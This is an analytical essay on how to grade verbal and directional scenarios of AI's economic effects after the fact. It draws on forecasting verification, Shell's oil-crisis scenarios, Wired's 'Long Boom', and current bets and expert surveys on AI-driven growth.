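# Scoring qualitative and directional scenarios of AI's economic impact after the fact

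## What a directional scenario claims and what scoring it involves

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy often describe the future in words instead of numbers. They write that jobs will disappear, productivity will rise, or change will come faster than governments expect. A scenario is a description of how the future might unfold, which its author may offer as a prediction, a possibility or a goal. Many scenarios consist largely of directional claims, which are claims that a quantity will rise, fall or stay about the same, without specifying how much. Scoring a scenario means comparing its claims with what happened and deciding how much credit the author deserves. Meteorologists do the same with their forecasts and call it verification.

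The economics commentary site Money and Banking argued in August 2026 that scenarios are the only practical tool because AI could end up anywhere from a useful office assistant to a machine that outperforms everyone at most tasks. That may well be right for people who have to set policy now, but it doesn't explain how anyone could tell, some years later, which authors had understood what was coming.

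An invented scenario of four sentences contains most of the difficulties:

> Employment in American call centres will fall. The national unemployment rate will reach 7% before the end of 2028. Companies will hire fewer new graduates because of AI. Productivity growth may pick up.

The unemployment claim is the easiest to check. It has a quantity, a threshold and a date, and the government publishes the rate every month, so a grader (a person or program that judges whether a claim came true) can look it up in early 2029. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021, and settled on "no" because the rate dropped below 5% before then. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for such a decision about what happened, made by a stated rule and from a stated source. Whoever writes the rule must still specify whether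 a single month at 7% counts or only a yearly average does. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract, since two careful readers who understand a question differently cannot both get a fair score.

A grader can find employment figures for the call centres but has to choose the starting year, the final year, and how small a drop still counts as "about the same". Without a final year, the claim is also very hard to prove wrong, because a single year of falling employment makes it true, and after a good year whoever made the claim can ask for more time. The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems in his study of expert predictions by fixing the period and the possible answers in advance. One of his questions, as paraphrased in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), was whether defence spending as a share of a country's expenditures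 would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten years.

The sentence about graduates claims that companies hired fewer of them and that AI was the cause. Statistics can settle the first claim. The second requires attribution, which means establishing that AI, and not something else, produced the change. Economists already disagree about a very similar case, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted generative AI did not account for it. With such data, a grader could mark the hiring claim as true but would have to leave the cause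 open.

"Productivity growth may pick up" cannot be proved wrong, because if productivity stagnates, the author can answer that a pickup was only a possibility. A grader could try to translate the hedge into a probability, but readers disagree about what such words mean, even words stronger than "may". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of probability judgements in Scotland, users of avalanche warnings put "likely" anywhere from below 10% to 100%, and 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. Avalanches are rare, which may pull the estimates down, but readers disagree in other contexts too. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may read "likely" as at least a 50% chance and another as at least 75%.

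Prominent people make claims of all these kinds, sometimes in a single statement. Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who argues that AI "will eliminate jobs". This claim has no date or size, and it could be true even if employment rises, since new jobs may outnumber the lost ones. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. His claim is far more specific than most because it has a range and a deadline. He also names AI as the cause and says only that it "could" have this effect.

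### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Before grading a scenario, it helps to know whether its author meant it as a forecast or a projection. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen. A projection works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says its ten-year employment figures are projections. It assumes an economy near full employment, no pandemic, no major new war and technological change at its past pace. According to a technical note to the Bureau's *Employment Projections* for 2025–2035, the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has historically. If unemployment is 12% in 2035, a grader will learn that the full-employment assumption failed, but little about how well the agency makes projections.

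A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", according to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines the scenarios used in climate research as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods", which excludes predictions. Others use the word more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) counts predictive work as scenarios too, though it notes that early scenario developers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. It classifies studies of the future by which of three questions their users want answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how a particular target can be reached.

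A scenario about what will happen is a prediction, and a grader can compare it directly with events. A scenario about what can happen explores possibilities. Corporate planners mostly write this kind, in small sets of contrasting futures, and they do not try to predict, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. A scenario about reaching a target describes a goal and a route to it. The oil company Shell built its Sky 2050 scenario by assuming that the world limits warming to 1.5°C this century and working backwards, so Shell will not have made a forecasting error if the world misses that target.

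Matching events may be the wrong test for exploratory scenarios. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning how much it helps someone make a decision. Meteorologists give the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value. A scenario of mass unemployment that never comes true could have low quality but high value if it led a government to repair its unemployment insurance in time.

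Authors' own labels do not always settle what a scenario claims. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but its figures are as exact as any forecaster's. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it describes unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, down 38%. Some investors seem to have taken it as more than a thought experiment, since Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of that week's market dip to the essay. In June 2028 anyone will be able to compare the figures with the data and see how close the economy came to the scenario. It would be unfair to treat that comparison as a test of Citrini's judgement about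 what was probable, because Citrini expressly gave none.

Authors also publish contrasting scenarios as a set and ask other people which one they expect. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and had economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public assign a probability to each. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario it can do almost all the five-day jobs, and in the rapid scenario it surpasses every freelance software engineer. The scenarios have a clear order, but nobody has measured how far apart they are. The order matters for scoring because someone who was sure of slow progress has made a worse mistake if progress turns out to be rapid than if it turns out to be moderate. Progress may also match different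 scenarios in different areas, such as moderate in software and slow in robotics, so respondents had to choose whichever scenario fitted best on balance.

### Being right, beating a baseline and being justly confident

Audits of old predictions often end by reporting a single hit rate, the percentage of graded claims that came true. Readers tend to treat it as the answer to three separate questions: whether the author was right, whether it was hard to be right, and whether the author's confidence was justified.

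The hit rate measures only whether the author was right, and it depends on how the grader handles vague wording. Muehlhauser collected examples of such wording while looking for evidence on how far ahead people can forecast. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Some vague claims can still be scored because they are true, or false, on every reasonable reading, but many cannot.

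How hard it was to be right depends on how well a much simpler method would have done. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years' time. An author could fill a book with such claims and get nearly all of them right. Scoring should therefore compare the author with a baseline, a simple forecast such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". Skill is the author's accuracy beyond that baseline. *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, gives a made-up year of rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days that year, so someone who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

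Whether a scenario scores well can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Tetlock could compare his experts with random guessing, which is right one time in three when the possible answers are "rise", "fall" and "about the same". In an economy where employment grows in most years, always answering "rise" would do much better, so beating chance is weak evidence of skill. For claims about particular occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections are a harder baseline to beat. They assume technological progress in line with history, so an author who expects AI to break with history ought to beat them.

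An author can also get the direction right and still be less accurate than the baseline. The median respondent in each of Karger and colleagues' groups expected gross domestic product, the total output of the economy, to grow 2.5% a year, while typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters were 2.0%. If growth turns out to be 2.2%, the median respondents will have been right that it would be higher than the typical forecasts. But they will have missed by 0.3 percentage points, and the typical forecasts by only 0.2.

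Calibration measures whether the confidence was justified by comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated author gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. Muehlhauser points out that a record of 50% correct should be judged differently depending on whether the forecaster was 90% or 50% confident each time. Calibration is also different from skill, because anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin tosses by saying 50% every time.

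Directional scenarios usually give no probabilities, so their authors' calibration can't be measured. Some forecasters of advanced AI do give probabilities, but hardly any of the events they forecast have come due. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and prepare for them, without arguing over exact probabilities. This is sensible advice for planners, but if forecasters stopped giving probabilities, they would also stop building the track record that the field lacks.

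### The steps of scoring

Scoring a scenario takes six steps. Their order matters because a grader who has already seen the outcome can easily adjust the earlier decisions to fit it.

1. Choose the form. The grader works out whether the author offered a prediction, a possibility or a goal, one story or a set, and whether any numbers, dates or probabilities came with it. Conditions belong here too. An author who writes that unemployment will soar if AI progress is rapid has claimed nothing about a world of slow progress. Metaculus treats its conditional questions this way: if the condition fails, it annuls the question and scores nobody.

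2. Split the narrative into claims that can each be true or false alone. The invented scenario has four sentences but five claims, since the sentence on graduates has one about hiring and one about its cause.

3. Match each claim to data. This means writing down the statistic, the publisher, the start and end dates and the smallest movement that counts as a change. Sometimes the data let the grader down. Somebody predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, which sounds precise enough. Researchers who tried to check it for Muehlhauser's organisation found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000 itself, and had to resort to some guesswork.

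4. Grade. Besides "yes" and "no", Metaculus allows "ambiguous", for cases where nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled", for cases where the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. Graders of scenarios need something similar, and also a policy for claims that got the direction right and the size or date wrong.

5. Compare with a baseline, by putting the simple forecast through the same claims, data and rules.

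6. Sum up, with the unclear claims in plain view. Suppose that by the end of 2028 call centres employ fewer people, unemployment has peaked at 5.5%, companies hire fewer graduates and economists still dispute why. The invented scenario then has two claims right, one wrong and two that no grader can settle (the cause of the hiring decline, and the productivity claim with its "may"). Its hit rate is 67% of the claims with a verdict, or 40% of all five. If call centres and graduate hiring were both shrinking before the author wrote a word, "the trend continues" would have got those two right as well.

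## How companies build scenarios and judge them afterwards

Corporate planners would object to this way of scoring because they want managers to judge a set of scenarios by the decisions it leads to. But planners and their employers also like to point out when a scenario has come true, and then it is fair to ask how much credit they deserve.

### How planners make a scenario set

Planners usually begin with a decision, such as whether to build more refineries. They list the driving forces, meaning the outside developments that will most affect the decision's outcome, and separate what is settled from what is open. Pierre Wack, the economist who made scenario planning famous at Shell, called the settled part "predetermined elements". These are events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gave the example of heavy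 monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and at Benares about a week after the rain.

The planners pick the two open forces that seem most important and most uncertain, and give each two possible outcomes. This makes a grid with four boxes, and each box becomes a story. Most practitioners work this way, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario planning. One of Wack's early experiments, at Shell's French subsidiary, had the same form. Natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and France would either keep the rules that favoured its national oil companies or liberalise them.

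The planners then work out what each story would mean for prices, sales and investment, and managers check their plans against every story. Planners call a plan robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

Wack was disappointed with the French grid. Crossing two obvious uncertainties helped the planners ask better questions, but it gave managers simplistic and conflicting strategies. Shell also relied on grids less than its reputation suggests. Wilkinson, who had worked on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, say in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that grids were never core to the company's practice. They trace the confusion to Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted grids at a consultancy, Global Business Network.

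### Why Wack left out the probabilities

Scenarios became a formal planning tool in the late 1950s at RAND, where Herman Kahn and other researchers described situations in which new weapons and strategies would have to work. Nuclear weapons had changed war so much that the past offered little guidance. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes Kahn as saying that scenarios can offer "ersatz experience" in such cases. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. He and Anthony Wiener later published a list of forecasts for the year 2000, which other researchers have graded. Shell drew on the institute's expertise for its work on the year 2000, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*.

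Shell had reason to look for a new way to plan. The computer-driven planning system it introduced in 1965 looked six years ahead, and Shell shut it down in the early 1970s because its forecasts were often wrong. Also in 1965, Shell put a planner called Ted Newland in what he remembered as "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" and told him to think about the future. Wack joined him in London a few years later.

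The American tradition attached probabilities to scenarios, and the French tradition concentrated on what should happen. Newland and Wack did neither and asked only that a scenario be plausible. Wack's main reason was that people come to rely on forecasts because they are often right, but forecasts fail when the world changes, which is when a good one matters most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

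Wack also didn't want managers to treat a set of scenarios as "quasi-forecasts, one of which may be right", as a profile of him, *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), puts it. When Shell gave managers three scenarios, they were tempted to take the middle one as the best guess, so from 1989 it usually wrote two. Wack had warned that people are also tempted to split the difference between an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one.

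Leaving out probabilities makes more sense for some readers than for others. Parson and colleagues, in work on climate scenarios summarised by the European Environment Agency, concluded that probabilities are most useful when a few measurable quantities distinguish the scenarios and the users are numerous and diverse. They are less useful when the scenarios are rich narratives and the users are few, similar and known to the scenario writers. Shell's internal scenarios fit this second description fairly well. Published scenarios about unemployment and growth are closer to the first, so Wack's reasons for leaving out probabilities don't automatically apply to them.

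### The oil crisis of 1973

Wack's team began with four scenarios. One was "surprise-free" and came almost entirely from the old planning system. The other three were a tripling of the producer governments' tax take, growth at half the expected rate, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers were used to risk, but they could do nothing with the scenarios, which gave them no basis for exercising their judgement.

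The team then studied the oil producers one by one. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, so it would do better by raising prices than pumping more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend all the revenue. No country had both large reserves and enough use for the money, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the rest of the world expected to buy.

In September 1972 Shell's team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was up for renegotiation, and prices rose substantially. In the B family there was enough energy, and most of these scenarios were meant to show how implausible that was. One required "three miracles", including success in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each province. If the results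 in each province were independent, the chance of success in just three provinces would be under 3%.

By 1973 the team regarded the disruption as predetermined but did not claim to know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. In October Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the crisis began.

Wack disliked forecasts, but he wrote that the A family had emerged as "the most likely outcome" and said of the 1973 disruption that "we knew it would happen". Under the IPCC glossary, calling a projection "most likely" makes it a forecast, so a grader may score the A family as one. It had the right direction, but its date was about two years too late and it was only partly right about the cause. The team had expected producers to hold back oil out of long-term self-interest, whereas the embargo was a response to Western support for Israel in the October 1973 war.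 The tight market that the team had described probably made the embargo more damaging.

How much credit a scenario deserves also depends on when it was issued. Wilkinson and Kupers count six scenarios issued in January 1973 and two more, about a likely energy shortage, nine months later. The last two deserve little credit as predictions because the oil embargo began that October.

The 1972 scenarios proved right, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months after he presented them. He says the embargo convinced the rest, and that Shell then adjusted faster because it had given its national companies more freedom to respond on their own. He wrote this twelve years later, while working as a scenario consultant.

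Accounts differ on how well Shell anticipated the crisis. A head of Shell's scenario team told EarthSky that scenarios had helped the company understand the oil price problems "in advance" and make good decisions. But Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the oil crises of the 1970s, better than other companies. The historian Keetie Sluyterman, whom they cite, says only that Shell was perhaps quicker to notice changes in markets and culture.

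A single famous success is also a poor sample. Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios by 2013, and an audit would have to grade all of them. The 1977 round included a "Carter Miracle" scenario, in which the American president's moral leadership restored confidence. The energy model behind the 2007 scenarios did not fit the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Shell's planners did, however, use it to trace the effects of a deep recession.

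### Judging scenarios by the decisions they change

One member of the scenario team recalled that when high oil prices arrived and colleagues congratulated them, the team answered that they were "personal trainers", not forecasters. On this view, a good scenario changes what managers notice and do, and it can succeed even if nothing in it happens. This is close to Murphy's distinction between a forecast's quality and its value. Hulme and Dessai, in a paper on British climate scenarios that the European Environment Agency summarises, separate three kinds of success: whether the future turned out as envisaged, whether the resulting decisions proved robust, and whether the people involved learned something.

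That standard is reasonable, but few people have tried to apply it. The agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that advocates claim. Most of the case studies look at one organisation and report a success. Only one study in the review measured company performance. The agency reports in its summary that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital, but in its bibliography it describes the results for the water companies as mixed. The clearer result for IT is only a correlation, and profitable firms may have more money to spend on planners. The agency found no study that went back to organisations that had used scenarios and thoroughly tested whether their strategies had proved more robust.

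*Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) provides better evidence, using documents and interviews to trace Shell's business in Russia from 1994 to 2016. Shell's scenarios missed some major events in the Russian energy market, but they anticipated that gas would become more important than oil, that control of the gas pipelines and terminals would matter, and that the government would interfere more. Vecchiato concludes that managers therefore noticed changes sooner and responded better, even to events that were not in any scenario. For almost a decade from 2009, Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia.

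This matches what practitioners say should happen, and the study covers real investments over two decades. But it doesn't compare Shell with a company that faced the same events without scenarios. Shell was also the first large energy company to sign a production-sharing agreement with the Russian government, in 1994, for what was then the world's largest integrated oil and gas field. That head start could explain much of Shell's later success.

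Tetlock's experiments suggest that scenarios can also do harm by making experts' probabilities less consistent. He asked experts for probabilities before and after they imagined many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must add up to 100%. The experts' totals were roughly 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to an account on the economics site Econlib (2006). Scaling that total back to 100% would reduce a 40% estimate to about 25%.

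The experts raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, and the specialists Tetlock calls "foxes" erred the most. Foxes draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, while "hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory. Foxes normally forecast better, but the hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and so were less affected by them. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same title, describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited. It also reports that exercises about actual past conditions helped experts remember their own predictions more accurately.

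A likely explanation is that a detailed story feels more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker thinks this error may help scenarios correct others. In one of his experiments, scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which reduced overconfidence. His result is compatible with Tetlock's, since people can become less sure of their favourite outcome and still give too much weight to all the others. Neither experiment tested whether scenarios improve a company's investments. Anyone who asks for probabilities straight after a scenario exercise should at least check that they add up to 100%.

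### Credit for a set that cannot be wrong

If a company publishes three scenarios, in which employment rises, falls or stays the same, one of them must come true, so the company has shown no foresight when it does. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) similarly criticizes vague predictions, because forecasters who appear to be wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or will happen later.

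Practitioners can reply that the scenarios were never meant to predict anything, and that managers who had considered falling employment were better prepared when it fell. I think this reply is consistent, as long as they don't also cite successes, such as the 1973 oil crisis, as proof that their scenarios work.

Wack held scenarios to a stricter standard than this reply implies, and a set of scenarios could fail it even without giving probabilities. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, he asked whether a set had led to action and what it had left out, because managers should not be able to look back and find that it missed important events.

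### Scoring a set without probabilities

The coverage test checks whether the outcome fell inside the range that the scenarios spanned. Wack reproduces a large oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand, which had a high and a low line. By 1984, actual demand was far outside that range.

Passing the test means little if the range was very wide. A set of scenarios with unemployment at 3%, 6% and 15% covers an outcome of 5%, but a forecast that unemployment would stay within its range of the past twenty years might have covered it too, with a narrower range. A grader should compare the set with a simple range like this. Grids need extra care because their boxes cover every combination of outcomes on their axes. Gas in France had to be either plentiful or scarce, and the rules had to either change or stay the same, so one of Wack's four boxes was certain to match the outcome. Such a grid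 fails only when something important happens that is not on either axis.

Planners leave out important things. The European Environment Agency cites two reviews of scenario studies. In the first, 20 studies on American national security mostly extrapolated the worries of the day. In the second, half of the 22 studies contained no sudden break with the past.

A grader can also ask which scenario fitted best, but one will always be closest, even if all of them were badly wrong. Wack habitually included a surprise-free scenario, which can serve as a baseline. If none of the contrasting scenarios came closer to events than the surprise-free one, the set showed no skill in describing change. The grader should choose which quantities to compare before looking at the results, since a scenario can be closest on oil prices and furthest off on growth.

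The predetermined elements are the easiest part to score. Planners present them as practically certain and include them in every story, so they are effectively forecasts. Shell's planners concluded around 1970 that the oil market would turn in favour of sellers, that spare production capacity would almost vanish, and that Gulf producers would corner the energy market for "perhaps 10 to 15 years". The market did turn, but a glut and a collapse in prices had followed by the time Wack's article appeared in 1985, so the producers' dominance lasted about 10 years at most.

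Planners can also add probabilities after they build the scenarios. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, proposes a method from RAND and Metaculus that breaks scenarios down into drivers and observable signals, then turns the signals into questions for forecasters. As the forecasts change, the planners use the new probabilities to update the scenarios. Once the questions resolve, others can score the forecasts.

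### The Long Boom

In July 1997 the technology magazine *Wired* published "The Long Boom", by Schwartz and Peter Leyden, the magazine's features editor. It promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. A sidebar listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirms that the list is genuine.

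Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) describes the spoilers as alternative scenarios, which would make Schwartz and Leyden's article a scenario set. Schwartz's comment there, that it is much harder to imagine how things go right than how they go wrong, suggests that he partly wanted to describe a future worth aiming for. But each spoiler is only a sentence or two long, and only the boom gets a story. A writer at The Good Men Project objects that by betting everything on one scenario, Schwartz and Leyden turned it into a forecast. This seems right, particularly as the magazine's cover said "We're facing" 25 good years, with no "may" or "could".

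The growth claim is the easiest to check. In a later book of the same name, Schwartz, Leyden and Joel Hyatt based their vision on sustainable growth of 4% to 6% a year, with low unemployment and no inflation, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20-Year Boom* reports. Over the following two decades or so, American growth averaged a little over 2%. World growth averaged roughly 3.5% to 4% with countries weighted by purchasing power, and about 3% at market exchange rates. The claim was clearly wrong for the United States and at best a near miss for the world. American growth had averaged about 3% over the previous 25 years, so a forecast that the trend would continue would have been closer.

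Two trends were supposed to drive the boom: faster technological progress, especially through the internet, and growing political and economic openness between countries. These were the closest things in the article to predetermined elements. The internet did spread, but openness did not keep growing for 25 years. In *The end of the Long Boom*, Dunn (2022) calls the central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy". That is a political judgement, but a grader would also have to mark the openness trend as failing well before 2022.

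The ten spoilers have proved much more accurate than the predicted boom. They include a new cold war between the United States and China, a nationalist Russia that threatens Europe, a rise in terrorism, soaring energy prices and a plague. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, suggests that basically all ten came true, but under strict grading at least three did not. Pollution has not caused the dramatic rise in cancer that the list warned of, and European integration did not break down, although Britain left the European Union. The plague was supposed to kill more than 200 million people, whereas COVID-19 killed tens of millions at most.

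Schwartz and Leyden also gave no probabilities for the spoilers, and some of them were fairly likely to begin with. For example, the twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any 25 years is slightly more than half.

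## Which forms of AI-economy scenario can be checked

Anyone can check the Long Boom's growth claim because it gives a percentage and a period. Current scenarios about AI and the economy vary a lot in how easily they can be checked. Some people have bet money on a particular government statistic, while others only rank AI against past inventions.

### Bets on a number

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on US labour productivity (output per hour worked), which grew slowly in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expects AI to speed up that growth, and Gordon doubts it will. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson's, quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private American businesses outside farming averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter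 of 2029.

The stake is $400, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), though Brynjolfsson considers the wager "more of a reputational bet". He notes that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits and expects AI to be much faster, since people can use it without special hardware or skills. Gordon doubts that AI can automate enough tasks to make much difference to the whole economy.

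Brynjolfsson is ahead. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, productivity grew by 2.3% a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. He will lose only if growth averages less than about 0.8% a year over the remaining 13 quarters. In August the Bureau had put the average at 2.1%. Around that time, the 14 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning.

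It is less clear how much skill a win would show. Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60% for Brynjolfsson to win. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%. A forecaster who expected growth to stay at its 2010s rate would have sided with Gordon, and one who expected it to return to the long-run average would have sided with Brynjolfsson without considering AI.

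*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets more careful terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year earlier. At these odds, his side should expect to gain only if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so the bet suggests that his side thought the chance was higher than that and the other side thought it was lower.

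Most of the terms close loopholes. The bettors measure from the peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and they exclude AI systems from the population even if official statistics someday include them. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. Brynjolfsson and Gordon's sentence doesn't specify whether first or revised figures count, which will matter if the average ends up near 1.8%.

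### Dated stories and scenario sets

A dated narrative gives a time for each event it describes. Examples are Citrini's memo, written as if in June 2028, and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story about the arrival of superhuman AI. The dates let a grader mark an event as early, on time or late. But the grader first has to decide how late an event can be before it counts as a miss, and which sentences are claims, since such stories often include invented companies that nobody expects to exist.

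Scenario sets often consist of several dated narratives. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures with two endings each. The futures, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, differ mainly in how quickly AI improves and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

The Centre for Future Generations started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, it removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. In its description of the method, the Centre explains that it considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

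This limits what a grader can conclude even when a story is plainly wrong. In Plateau, a lack of investment and fresh data stops companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026), reports that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and that models are improving steadily. Plateau therefore got an important development wrong, but the Centre did not make a forecasting error, because it called the story plausible but never likely.

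The Centre did make one prediction about the whole set, writing that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" and that there is no business-as-usual scenario. A grader could score this prediction if someone defined "disruptive". Without a business-as-usual scenario, the set has no baseline like the surprise-free story Wack included.

### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

The survey by Karger and colleagues, published as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, combines a set of scenarios with numbers. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 policy researchers, plus 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited,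 so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both without assuming any scenario and under each one. On average, economists put the chance of slow progress by 2030 at 38.6%, moderate progress at 47.4% and rapid progress at 14.0%. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% a year without assuming a scenario and 3.3% under rapid progress. For 2045–2049, their median forecast under rapid progress was 3.5%, compared with 5.3% among the AI company staff and policy researchers.

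The forecasts for rapid progress are the most interesting in the survey because the researchers found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. But the economists estimate an 86% chance that progress will be slower, in which case nobody can score these forecasts.

A grader also needs to convene a panel of experts to decide which scenario occurred, because the researchers asked respondents which one such a panel would pick as the best overall match. The choice will be hard, since progress may be uneven and an ability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. The panel should have a voting rule, and it should decide before seeing the economic figures. Otherwise, its members may call progress rapid because growth was high.

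Even with a clear verdict, the growth forecasts may be hard to tell apart. When the researchers pooled the economists' uncertainty, the middle 80% of outcomes for 2025–2029 ran from 0.7% to 4.6% growth overall and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress, so growth of 3% would fit both.

A grader should also score individual respondents instead of the published medians. The economists' median forecasts of productivity growth in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities, give about 2.4% a year, while their median overall forecast was 2.0%. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because medians of different people's answers don't have to add up, but neither figure is the view of a particular economist.

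### Ranking AI against past inventions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which co-ran the Chicago Fed survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of monthly surveys. The institute has asked the panel's experts to place AI on the "Technological Richter Scale", which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The scale goes up to 10, and past inventions illustrate its levels. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity would choose a higher number than someone who compares it to social media.

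Like slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, the levels are ranked, but the distances between them aren't measured. No statistical agency will publish AI's level, so a grader again needs judges. The judges need to know which stage of electricity's history to compare AI with. If electricity took 30 years to produce large economic benefits, AI in 2035 could look minor next to electricity today but impressive next to electricity after its first decade. Judges could reasonably differ by a level or more, so forecasters should see the rule for combining the judges' votes before answering.

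| Form | Example | What a grader still needs | What the grader can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric bet | Brynjolfsson against Gordon | A rule for revised data | Which side won |
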